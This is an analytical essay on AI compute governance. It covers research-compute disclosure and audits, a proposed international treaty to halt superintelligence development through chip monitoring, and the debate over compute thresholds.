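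Dean and Larsen suggest that every two weeks a company publish its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would draw these projects at random, in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute reported outside capabilities belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

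To make false reports punishable, the proposal would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to financial filings or direct regulation. SB 53 would miss a company whose efficient models all stayed below its threshold of 10^26 operations, even though that company's research might be moving fastest.

### What an auditor could check

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. Nobody has yet tried the system at a leading company.

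With an error of 6% of total compute, an audit could show officials whether a company had shifted its effort. If the company reported 20% for capabilities research, the true share might be 26%, which is still far from 66%. But the audit couldn't rule out one large secret training run. For the company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, about the number that Heim and colleagues estimated could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days.

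The split between training and inference is much easier to check than the split between safety and capabilities research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, and its allocation to training or inference, among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. The Institute for Progress explains one way to distinguish training from inference with power meters. Training tends to keep chips busier and produces large, coordinated peaks in power use, while power use during inference is lower and steadier. Nobody knows how well this works when an operator deliberately disguises one as the other. Even a perfect meter could not separate safety research from capabilities research, because the same experiment can serve both and draws the same power either way.

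Another method is to re-run a small random sample of a company's jobs and check whether the results match its log. This could confirm that the log describes real work, but it would miss any chips the company left out. A registry of chip sales would help auditors find those chips by letting them compare the company's purchases with its log. The Institute for Progress concedes that none of its proposed technologies is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on them.

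### Reading the pace of research

The situational-awareness argument for compute reporting is that a government can learn from the data without assuming that more compute means a more capable model. This is a reply to critics who might accept the points above but still object that compute is the wrong thing to measure if capability no longer depends on it.

Compute used for research is a measure of research effort. If a company doubles it, the company is running more experiments, larger ones, or more AI researchers. Officials can know this before any new model exists and without knowing what the experiments will find. The measure becomes more useful as AI agents take over the research, because a company could then multiply its research effort without any change in headcount.

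Officials can also use the data to detect decoupling. A government that only tests models can see that they are improving but not why. If the gains come from larger training runs, few developers can follow soon, and export controls on chips will slow them further. If the gains come from better methods, many developers may follow, and money is better spent on defences. With compute data as well as tests, officials can start to tell these cases apart.

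| What happens to compute while test scores rise | Most likely explanation | Who can probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute rises in step | Scale | The few who can pay for it |
| Training compute is flat, and compute per task rises | Inference scaling | Anyone with a similar model and enough chips to run it |
| Training compute is flat, and research compute rises | Better methods, found through many experiments | Anyone who learns the methods |
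| All of it is flat | A cheap new idea, copying from a stronger model, or a false report | Possibly many developers |

In the last row, a critic of compute thresholds would say that compute no longer matters. An official could reach that conclusion only by seeing from the compute figures that compute had not changed.

The official could also calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. If a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and matched its test scores with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027, the compute needed for that capability fell fivefold in a year. At that rate, by the head-start formula from the discussion of DeepSeek, a follower with the same methods but a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 1.4 years behind. Outside researchers can't do this reliably for companies that keep their compute secret, because they may have to infer the compute from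 the models' performance.

All of this depends on good capability tests, which may not be available. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, officials would know how much effort went into research but not what it produced, and could estimate the pace only loosely. The reply also applies only to developers that report. A small laboratory that distils a strong model will not appear in the figures, although a test that finds a very capable model from an unlisted company is evidence of decoupling.

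### What a report is worth

Better information has value only if it can change what a government does. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that AI research is about to produce dangerous progress. The government can prevent all the harm by preparing, for instance by strengthening hospital computer systems against attack, at a cost of 4. If it doesn't prepare and the danger arrives, it loses 10.

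With no report, preparing costs 4 and not preparing costs 3 on average (30% of 10), so the government doesn't prepare.

Now suppose that the government receives a report on research compute that correctly indicates danger or safety 80% of the time. The report gives a correct alarm in 24% of all cases (0.3 × 0.8) and a false alarm in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). After an alarm, the chance of danger is 24 ÷ 38, or 63%. The average loss from not preparing would then be 6.3, so the government prepares. With no alarm, the chance of danger is under 10%, and the government does not prepare.

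expected cost = 0.38 × 4 + 0.06 × 10 = 2.12

The 0.06 is the chance that danger arrives without an alarm. The report is worth 3 − 2.12 = 0.88, so a government should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

| How often the report is right | Chance of danger after an alarm | What the government does after an alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | – | – | 3 |
| 60% | 39% | Nothing | 3 |
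| 80% | 63% | Prepares | 2.12 |
| 100% | 100% | Prepares | 1.2 |

A report that is right 60% of the time is more accurate than a coin toss but has no value here, because an alarm raises the chance of danger to only 39% and preparing makes sense only above 40% (4 ÷ 10). The break-even accuracy is about 61%. Supporters of compute reporting therefore need to name a decision that the data could change and argue that the data are accurate enough to change it, rather than argue only that some information is better than none.

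A report can be less accurate and still be useful when preparing costs less. If preparing cost 3.5 instead of 4, the government would act on an alarm even from the 60% report, so that report would have some value again. If preparing cost 4 and officials mistook the 60% report for an 80% one, acting on its alarms would cost them 3.04 on average, slightly more than ignoring it.

False reassurance can do more damage when a government is already worried. Suppose the chance of danger is 50%, preparing means a loss of 4, and facing the danger unprepared means a loss of 10. Without a report, the government prepares, because not preparing would mean an average loss of 5. Now suppose it receives a report that it believes is 80% accurate, so it prepares only if the report raises an alarm. But developers have labelled so much research as harmless that the report raises an alarm in only 20% of cases,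 whether or not there is danger. The government then prepares 20% of the time, which adds 0.8 to its average loss, and faces danger unprepared 40% of the time, which adds 4. Trusting the report has raised its expected loss from 4 to 4.8.

A disclosure in percentages could mislead officials even if the company didn't cheat. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute reduces the compute for that research by a factor of 3.3. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, the research would have as much compute as before in about ten months, while its share stayed at 20%. Reports should therefore give total GPU-hours as well as shares. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log GPU-hours, but their example disclosures show only percentages.

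### Secrets, labels and staff

The right categories depend on who will see the report. The Institute for Progress's categories follow the technical stages of development, which makes them fairly easy to audit but also the most useful to a rival. For example, in late 2024 a competitor could have seen in such a report that a company was expanding its reinforcement learning, and copied the strategy months before the company released a model. Dean and Larsen's categories follow the purpose of the work, which would reveal less about methods but make it easier to dispute where a project belongs.

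The Institute for Progress thinks commercial worries are manageable, because most leading companies already understand the general science and the public interest in each company's figures is very strong. The first reason is weaker when a company is changing its strategy, since rivals may not know about the change. A government that mainly wants the data for itself could avoid most of the problem by keeping detailed reports confidential and publishing industry totals some months later.

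Keeping reports confidential doesn't settle how to label the research. Dean and Larsen admit they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. The developer knows most about such a project and has a reason to describe it favourably, particularly if a limit depends on the answer. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for research. California's recommendations include a power to cap AI's role in designing its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Once a cap applies to a figure, companies have a strong motive to keep it low, which makes it less trustworthy.

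AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes avoiding this problem by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors would mostly check that the work was public instead of judging its purpose. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would be funding work that every competitor could use. The paper also describes a drawback, which is that a company may keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and the experiments would then reveal less about its real models.

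A simpler option is to ask developers to make fewer judgements about how to classify their compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project uses upstream of the final system, whatever each job was for. A report that listed only the totals for training, other research and serving customers would show whether research was speeding up, but it would combine safety and capabilities work. That is too coarse for a limit on capabilities research but probably good enough for situational awareness.

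Government agencies also have to be able to use what they receive. If five companies each described 30 projects every two weeks, officials would get 3,900 descriptions a year. Two people could read them all if each took an hour. Judging whether the descriptions are true takes expertise and access inside the companies, both of which are much scarcer. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, and to place some of its staff inside the companies. ChinaTalk mentions a figure of $10 million for CAISI, about an eighth of that amount. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), says that only people with access to chips can do the research needed to hold the laboratories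 accountable.

Officials can build up expertise while the data accumulate, which makes a lack of staff a weaker argument against reporting. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments introduce reporting duties as soon as possible, arguing that these duties increase regulatory capacity without creating significant barriers to innovation. Starting early also gives officials a baseline, which an agency would lack if it began collecting figures only after research had sped up.

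## A proposed international halt enforced by compute limits

The 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from audits is tolerable when officials only want to track a company's effort, but enforcing a ban requires much more accurate figures. At a very large company, an error of that size could hide 60,000 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could in about twelve hours perform 10^24 operations, the most that a proposed international treaty would let anyone use to train a model.

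*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty drafted by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the team defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the halt could last for decades. The team argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt. It acknowledges that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the US lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

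Mistakes are more serious under a halt than in a reporting scheme, where a company that leaves a training run out of a quarterly report gives officials an incomplete picture. If inspectors miss a banned run, it could produce the system the treaty is meant to prevent. False alarms are also serious, because the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt another country's project.

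### Three limits on training

| Training run | Rule | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over $1.4 million |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declared, approved and monitored | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Under $14,000 |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Over $140,000 |

The proposed ban on training starts at a tenth of the European compute threshold and would have applied to DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, and because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute.

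The limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall downloaded copies, but it can forbid large improvements to them. Turning V3 into R1 took up to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have been close to the limit or over it. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to copy R1's skills took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP and would have needed no approval. This gap matters less for a halt than for the European rules, because a model trained to copy another model's skills doesn't usually surpass it.

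For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body would monitor the training and could pause it. It could also exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The monitoring is also meant to show the coalition how capable a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can be from one year to the next, so that it can adjust the limits.

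### Finding the chips and watching them

Nobody can observe from outside whether a computation has reached 10^24 operations, so the draft also limits how much computing speed anyone can keep undeclared. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

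Inspectors would use cameras in the declared facilities, measure power and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared jobs. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs far more communication than inference. If these measures did not give enough certainty, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards and halt production at any factory it could not monitor.

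The hardest part is finding undeclared chips. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, similarly conclude that satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100s, or 625 times the treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had located the buildings holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked for large sites, so intelligence agencies should do better.

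Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as compute limits are lowered, this search will fail before the rest of the system does. Guarding known chips and tracking new ones stay feasible for longer, because inspectors deal with each chip individually and few companies can make chips. If no new chips go untracked, the search has to succeed only once, when the treaty starts.

As written, the draft would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, and it does not discuss this weakness. Inspecting a suspicious site requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers.

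### How long the limits would last

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, so he is describing the weak points of a proposal he supports. He assumes efficiency gains of 3× to 60× a year, the range discussed earlier. A dangerous model would eventually take less compute than the limit allows, so the limit on monitored chips would have to come down. Such a model would also eventually fit on a cluster of unmonitored chips small enough to escape the rules. If progress continued long enough, it would need only a single consumer graphics card, and Barnett thinks compute-based control would then probably be infeasible.

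A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take only 10^22 after ln 100 ÷ ln r years, according to the erosion formula used earlier for DeepSeek. The last column of the table uses the treaty team's figures for the speed of a 16-chip cluster, which could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until a 10^24 capability costs 10^22 | Years until 16 H100s could train it in 90 days |
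|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.5 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would drop below the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years. At 60× a year, it would do so after 1.1 years. The same times apply to any hundredfold fall. An undeclared cluster becomes a problem in less than half the time, because its owner would ignore the duty to seek approval.

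Lowering the limits helps only for a while. To keep the same protection if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the coalition would have to lower the largest cluster allowed to go undeclared from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. In the third year, it would have to start monitoring single chips.

Training is also the last stage that is fairly easy to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train an advanced model, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would fit on a cluster that the treaty does not cover. A country also cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Existing models can do more with extra inference, although Ruiloba Portilla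 found that the gains level off and that training limits therefore still matter.

### Limiting research as well

All these times depend on how fast methods improve. The treaty's compute limits might slow that improvement by themselves, since researchers need chips to try out ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this with 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original publication to add up the operations in its experiments and estimate the combined speed of the chips. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

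A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the innovations. A cap of eight H100s, half of what the treaty lets anyone keep undeclared, would also have allowed about half. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips of the time, 1/250 of the amount that would need approval. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, for example.

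Caps may have more effect in future. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the medians for this group will reach 10^24 FLOP of compute and about 1,000 H100s of hardware by 2028. But the study adds up all the experiments in a publication, while the treaty limits each training run separately. A team could use 10^24 FLOP in total without doing any banned runs, provided inspectors approved the larger ones.

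The study has errors in both directions. Publications leave out failed experiments, so the true compute was higher and a cap would have hurt more. But researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, which would reduce the cap's effect. The study also omits closed models and post-training, the source of R1's gains. "About half" is therefore a loose figure, but only a very large error would overturn the main finding that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

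The treaty would therefore restrict research directly, including work on better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for them. Steady research progress would gradually weaken the compute limits. A sudden advance could weaken them without warning, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Finally, an entirely different approach to AI might need few chips.

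The restrictions would have to hold efficiency gains to about 26% a year to ensure that a capability that initially takes 10^24 FLOP to train still takes at least 10^22 FLOP twenty years later, because 1.26^20 is roughly 100. The low estimate of the current rate is 200% a year.

To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. For large language models, this is more practical than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach unnoticed. If AI systems do the research, watching human researchers will achieve much less. The draft relies on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing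 the research. That judgement looked less reliable by the time of the AI employees' open letter a year later.

### Which monitoring methods exist

In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 methods for governing AI through hardware, separate from the 20 he assessed for inference. He finds that the hardware methods a treaty most needs are mostly the least developed.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
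| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, inspections of buildings, export controls |
| Near-term | A chip registry; checking a chip's location from the time its signals take to arrive |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip itself, cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

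Location checks look inexpensive. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers around the world and cost under $1 million over several years. Operation counters are much further from ready. The H100 already has some, but its makers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. The secure mode that could certify what a chip is doing does not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include every large training run.

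Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the advanced methods, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. He estimates that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more hopeful view, chip-making could be too widespread for governments to impose such features. Efficiency gains leave even less time. At 3× a year, they cut the compute needed for a given capability about 700-fold in six years, so without limits on research the counters would arrive too late to enforce the intended thresholds.

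The treaty could start before the technology is mature, because it relies first on inspectors on site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can always cut a facility's power as a last resort. Immature technology therefore makes the halt more expensive, since more chips have to stay off, but the halt is still possible at declared sites.

### Start early, or not at all

Barnett concludes from all this that governments should begin monitoring now, whether or not they ever want a halt. Nobody can make the world forget a better algorithm, and chips are hard to gather up once they have spread. There may also be no clear warning, because nobody knows how much spread is too much or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He recommends:

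- locating existing chips and building tamper-resistant location checks into new ones;
- encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips;
- limiting the spread of chip-making equipment;
- requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware;
- paying for research on verification, and opening talks between the United States and China.

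None of these steps halts anything, and several match the Institute for Progress's low-regret list.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion, that such a short-lived policy isn't worth adopting. Suppose the halt must last three years to justify the effort of setting it up. It would be worthwhile at 3× a year, when the limits last 4.2 years, but not at 6×, when they last 2.6. Negotiation also uses up time. The START nuclear treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent talks, and nine years at 3× would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 20,000. Two critics whom Ansari discusses come close to this position. Hooker calls fixed compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best.

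A pause can also break down for reasons unrelated to algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As stocks of compute grow, a country that cheated would catch up ever faster. Cooperation lasts until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains. In one example, cooperation lasts nearly 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that reducing the cost of verification could make a pause last usefully longer.

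The sceptical argument is strong against a halt that limits only compute, but weaker if limits on research work even moderately well. Cutting efficiency gains from 3× to 1.5× a year would lengthen the 4.2 years to more than eleven, so a sceptic also has to show that governments couldn't achieve that cut. The argument is weakest against the first steps on Barnett's list. A chip registry costs far less than a halt and would also help to enforce export controls, even if no government signed the treaty. Searching for every group of 17 chips is harder to justify on those grounds, because only a ban needs that much certainty.

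## Whether compute policy assumes one view of AI progress

Most critics of compute policy object to measures much milder than a halt. They argue that rules about training compute make sense only to people who believe that AI advances through larger and larger training runs at a few companies. On this view, a government that adopts such rules writes one side's forecast into law. This argument is hard to judge as a whole because it combines several assumptions, and each rule depends on only some of them.

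### Four premises

Someone who wants a government to watch or limit large training runs may rely on any of these premises:

1. Scale: capability comes mainly from training compute.
2. Concentration: only a few companies can build the most capable models.
3. Training: the danger arises more when a developer trains a model than when people use it.
4. Capacity: a government can understand what it learns and act on it.

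| Instrument | Scale | Concentration | Training | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold that triggers safety tests | Roughly | Only to keep costs down | Partly | Yes |
| Cloud reports on large training runs | Roughly | Only to keep costs down | Yes | Yes |
| Reports on clusters and how companies use them | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Rules that apply because of a company's size or spending | No | Yes | No | Yes |

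A cap depends on all four premises, so critics are largely right that it assumes one view of AI progress. A threshold can work with a looser link between compute and capability. It depends only partly on the training premise, because tests before release can show what a model can do but not where someone will use it. Reports on clusters depend on neither premise. Every instrument requires a capable government, but this is not an assumption about how AI progresses.

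Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is an unusually explicit statement of the view critics have in mind. Davidson assumed that enough training compute would produce AI that could do all the cognitive work people do, and he modelled how soon that could happen. In his model, AI also speeds up its own development as it takes over more of the research. But he measured progress in "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms are eight times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 8 × 10^25.

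Someone can therefore accept Davidson's framework and still reject a fixed threshold in ordinary FLOP, since the same number of operations produces more capability every year. Heim and Koessler list effective compute among the better indicators of risk, but they consider it much harder to measure than plain training compute. They also acknowledge that training compute indicates risk only as long as scaling laws hold, and that it could stop doing so if another approach replaced deep learning or if pre-training came to matter less.

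### Hooker's case against thresholds

The most detailed criticism is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language-model company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a shorter version for policymakers, so the two are not independent criticisms.

Hooker starts with the scale premise. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Some small models also beat far larger ones. Cohere's own Aya 23, for example, outperformed BLOOM with less than 5% as many parameters.

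This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 176-billion-parameter model, the size of BLOOM, would take less than that if it used fewer than about 680 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence for Hooker's argument than her own examples, because it matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute.

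Hooker also doubts that anyone knows where to put a threshold. Researchers have shown that scaling laws hold for how well a model predicts text, but not for most of the abilities that worry governments. They often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while many other abilities have improved erratically. She complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

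Cohere quotes one justification from the European Commission, that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the compute threshold well enough. That is a decent reason to test those models, but it doesn't justify assuming that models below the threshold are safe, which is the assumption Hooker's evidence weakens most.

The US order's separate threshold for biological models shows how a threshold can include models it shouldn't and miss models it should cover. Hooker reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 10^23 threshold sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. The threshold also covered only models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer who kept that data just under half of the total would face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

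Even a perfect measure of capability would not fully measure risk. Two models can use the same amount of compute even if only one has had safety training, and a weak model can do harm when used in a hospital. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage, regardless of whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

The defenders mostly agree with Hooker. Heim and Koessler think most AI requirements shouldn't depend on training compute. They want rules about bias in hiring or education to apply to the use of AI, and rules about privacy and copyright to apply to general-purpose models of every size. They still disagree with Hooker about rare, very large harms, where waiting for evidence from use could mean acting too late.

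Hooker proposes a moving line. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combines several measures of risk. The European Union defines its poverty line similarly, at 60% of median income, so the line rises with wages. Hooker would also compare models only with others of their kind, because a language model takes far more compute than most biological ones. With a single line for all models, developers who serve many languages would be at a disadvantage, since each extra language takes more compute. (Cohere is one of those developers.)

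She expects her system to give regulators a predictable number of models to examine, but a percentile threshold fixes only the share of reported models they examine. If developers report 400 models, the top 5% is 20 models. If they report another 400 trivial ones, the top 5% becomes 40, and regulators have to examine 20 models they would otherwise have left alone.

Her system would also require more reporting than a fixed threshold. A regulator can't identify the top 5% without data on the other 95%, so Hooker bases the percentile on annual reports. Although she is the best-known critic of compute thresholds, her system would have governments collect data from many more developers than existing laws do. She accepts that compute may remain one part of the index, provided regulators properly define how to count it.

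### What a first filter has to do

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises some relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. In their view, a threshold should help regulators identify potentially dangerous models and make companies spend enough on understanding them. Regulators can also require a few precautions for models above the threshold, such as protecting the weights, but should lift them if tests show they are unnecessary. A first filter also has to work early and cheaply, which for now rules out capability tests and user counts.

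Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends thresholds mainly on grounds of cost. Without some way to choose which models to test, a regulator would have to require expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, and many start-ups, unlike the largest companies, could not afford them.

The cost argument is sound but limited. In a hypothetical example, developers release 1,000 models in a year, and ten are dangerous. A full test costs $1 million and always finds the danger.

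| Models that get a full test | Number tested | Dangerous models found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 10 | $1,000 million |
| Those above a compute threshold, strong link to danger | 40 | 9 | $40 million |
| Those above a compute threshold, weak link | 40 | 3 | $40 million |
| The top 40 on a quick benchmark | 40 | 8 | $50 million |

When the link is weak, the threshold misses seven of the ten dangerous models. Using it costs $13 million for each dangerous model found, compared with $100 million when regulators test everything, but the savings don't make up for the missed models.

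The last row assumes a quick benchmark that costs $10,000 per model, similar to Cohere's suggestion that regulators concentrate on models in the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks. This would give regulators a third option besides a compute threshold and full tests for every model. However, they can run a benchmark only after training, and a developer might deliberately make its model score poorly. Compute would still be the better filter before training, and a benchmark could then identify some of the models that a compute threshold missed.

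In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and capability to weaken only gradually. They thought improvements made after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Regulators could allow for such improvements by setting the threshold lower, with a safety buffer of about tenfold. If Epoch AI is right that reasoning methods let developers match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, those methods have used up that buffer. Distillation can reduce the compute needed even further, and Ord argues that heavy use of inference could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it.

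OpenAI's o1 had just drawn attention to this problem when Transformer suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps inference. Alternatively, a law could cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge". It is also a substantial concession, because someone then has to look for capable models below the threshold. The European Commission already has a similar power to designate models but has not yet used it.

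Compute can also be evidence without any threshold. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Matteo Pistillo and three co-authors, including Heim, suggest several uses under existing law. In a negligence case, a court may ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, and a very large training run would be some evidence that the developer should have expected powerful abilities. Officials could also use compute as a sign of danger when assessing national security threats, or as a factor when weighing a regulation's costs and benefits.

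These uses rely less on the scale premise, because a court or an agency can consider compute alongside everything else it knows. One risk is that the developer of an efficient but dangerous model might argue that its low compute made the harm unforeseeable. A court that knew about DeepSeek should reject that argument, but it would need expert evidence to do so.

### Whether a high line spares small developers

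Heim and Koessler argue, as does Transformer, that thresholds protect small companies because training compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million and one of 10^25 costs $7 million. The $70 million figure is about half the estimate used earlier for California's law, partly because they assume a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic.

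The protection weakens as chips improve. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the estimate Heim and Koessler use, a $70 million run would cost about $19 million four years later, even without better algorithms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. One company can release many of these models, but even if each released five, the 165 models would come from 33 companies, more than the handful that Transformer expected to have to comply.

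Transformer's claim assumes that governments slowly raise the threshold. Raising it spares small companies, but it also exempts models that would have counted as worrying a few years earlier. The article deals only with spotting dangerous capabilities when they first emerge, and its claim about small developers is reasonable for that purpose. But a government that also wants to know when those capabilities reach smaller companies cannot promise to exempt those companies.

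The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom accounted fairly well for cheaper chips. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. When 10^26 operations cost $140 million, the cost condition made no difference. If that price halved, a developer would have to use more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The threshold would rise automatically as compute got cheaper, but it would not adjust for better algorithms. A condition on revenue, like the one California later adopted for its heavier duties, protects small companies more directly.

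### Resilience instead of restriction

Hooker and Cohere accept that regulators should single out risky models for scrutiny, but disagree with the defenders about how to choose them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), question whether finding and restricting powerful models should be the aim. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They contrast nonproliferation, which restricts who can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which prepares society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

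They argue against nonproliferation by disputing the premise that only a few organisations can build advanced AI. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and well-funded companies and governments can afford even the most expensive training runs. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Malicious developers can ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep restrictions effective.

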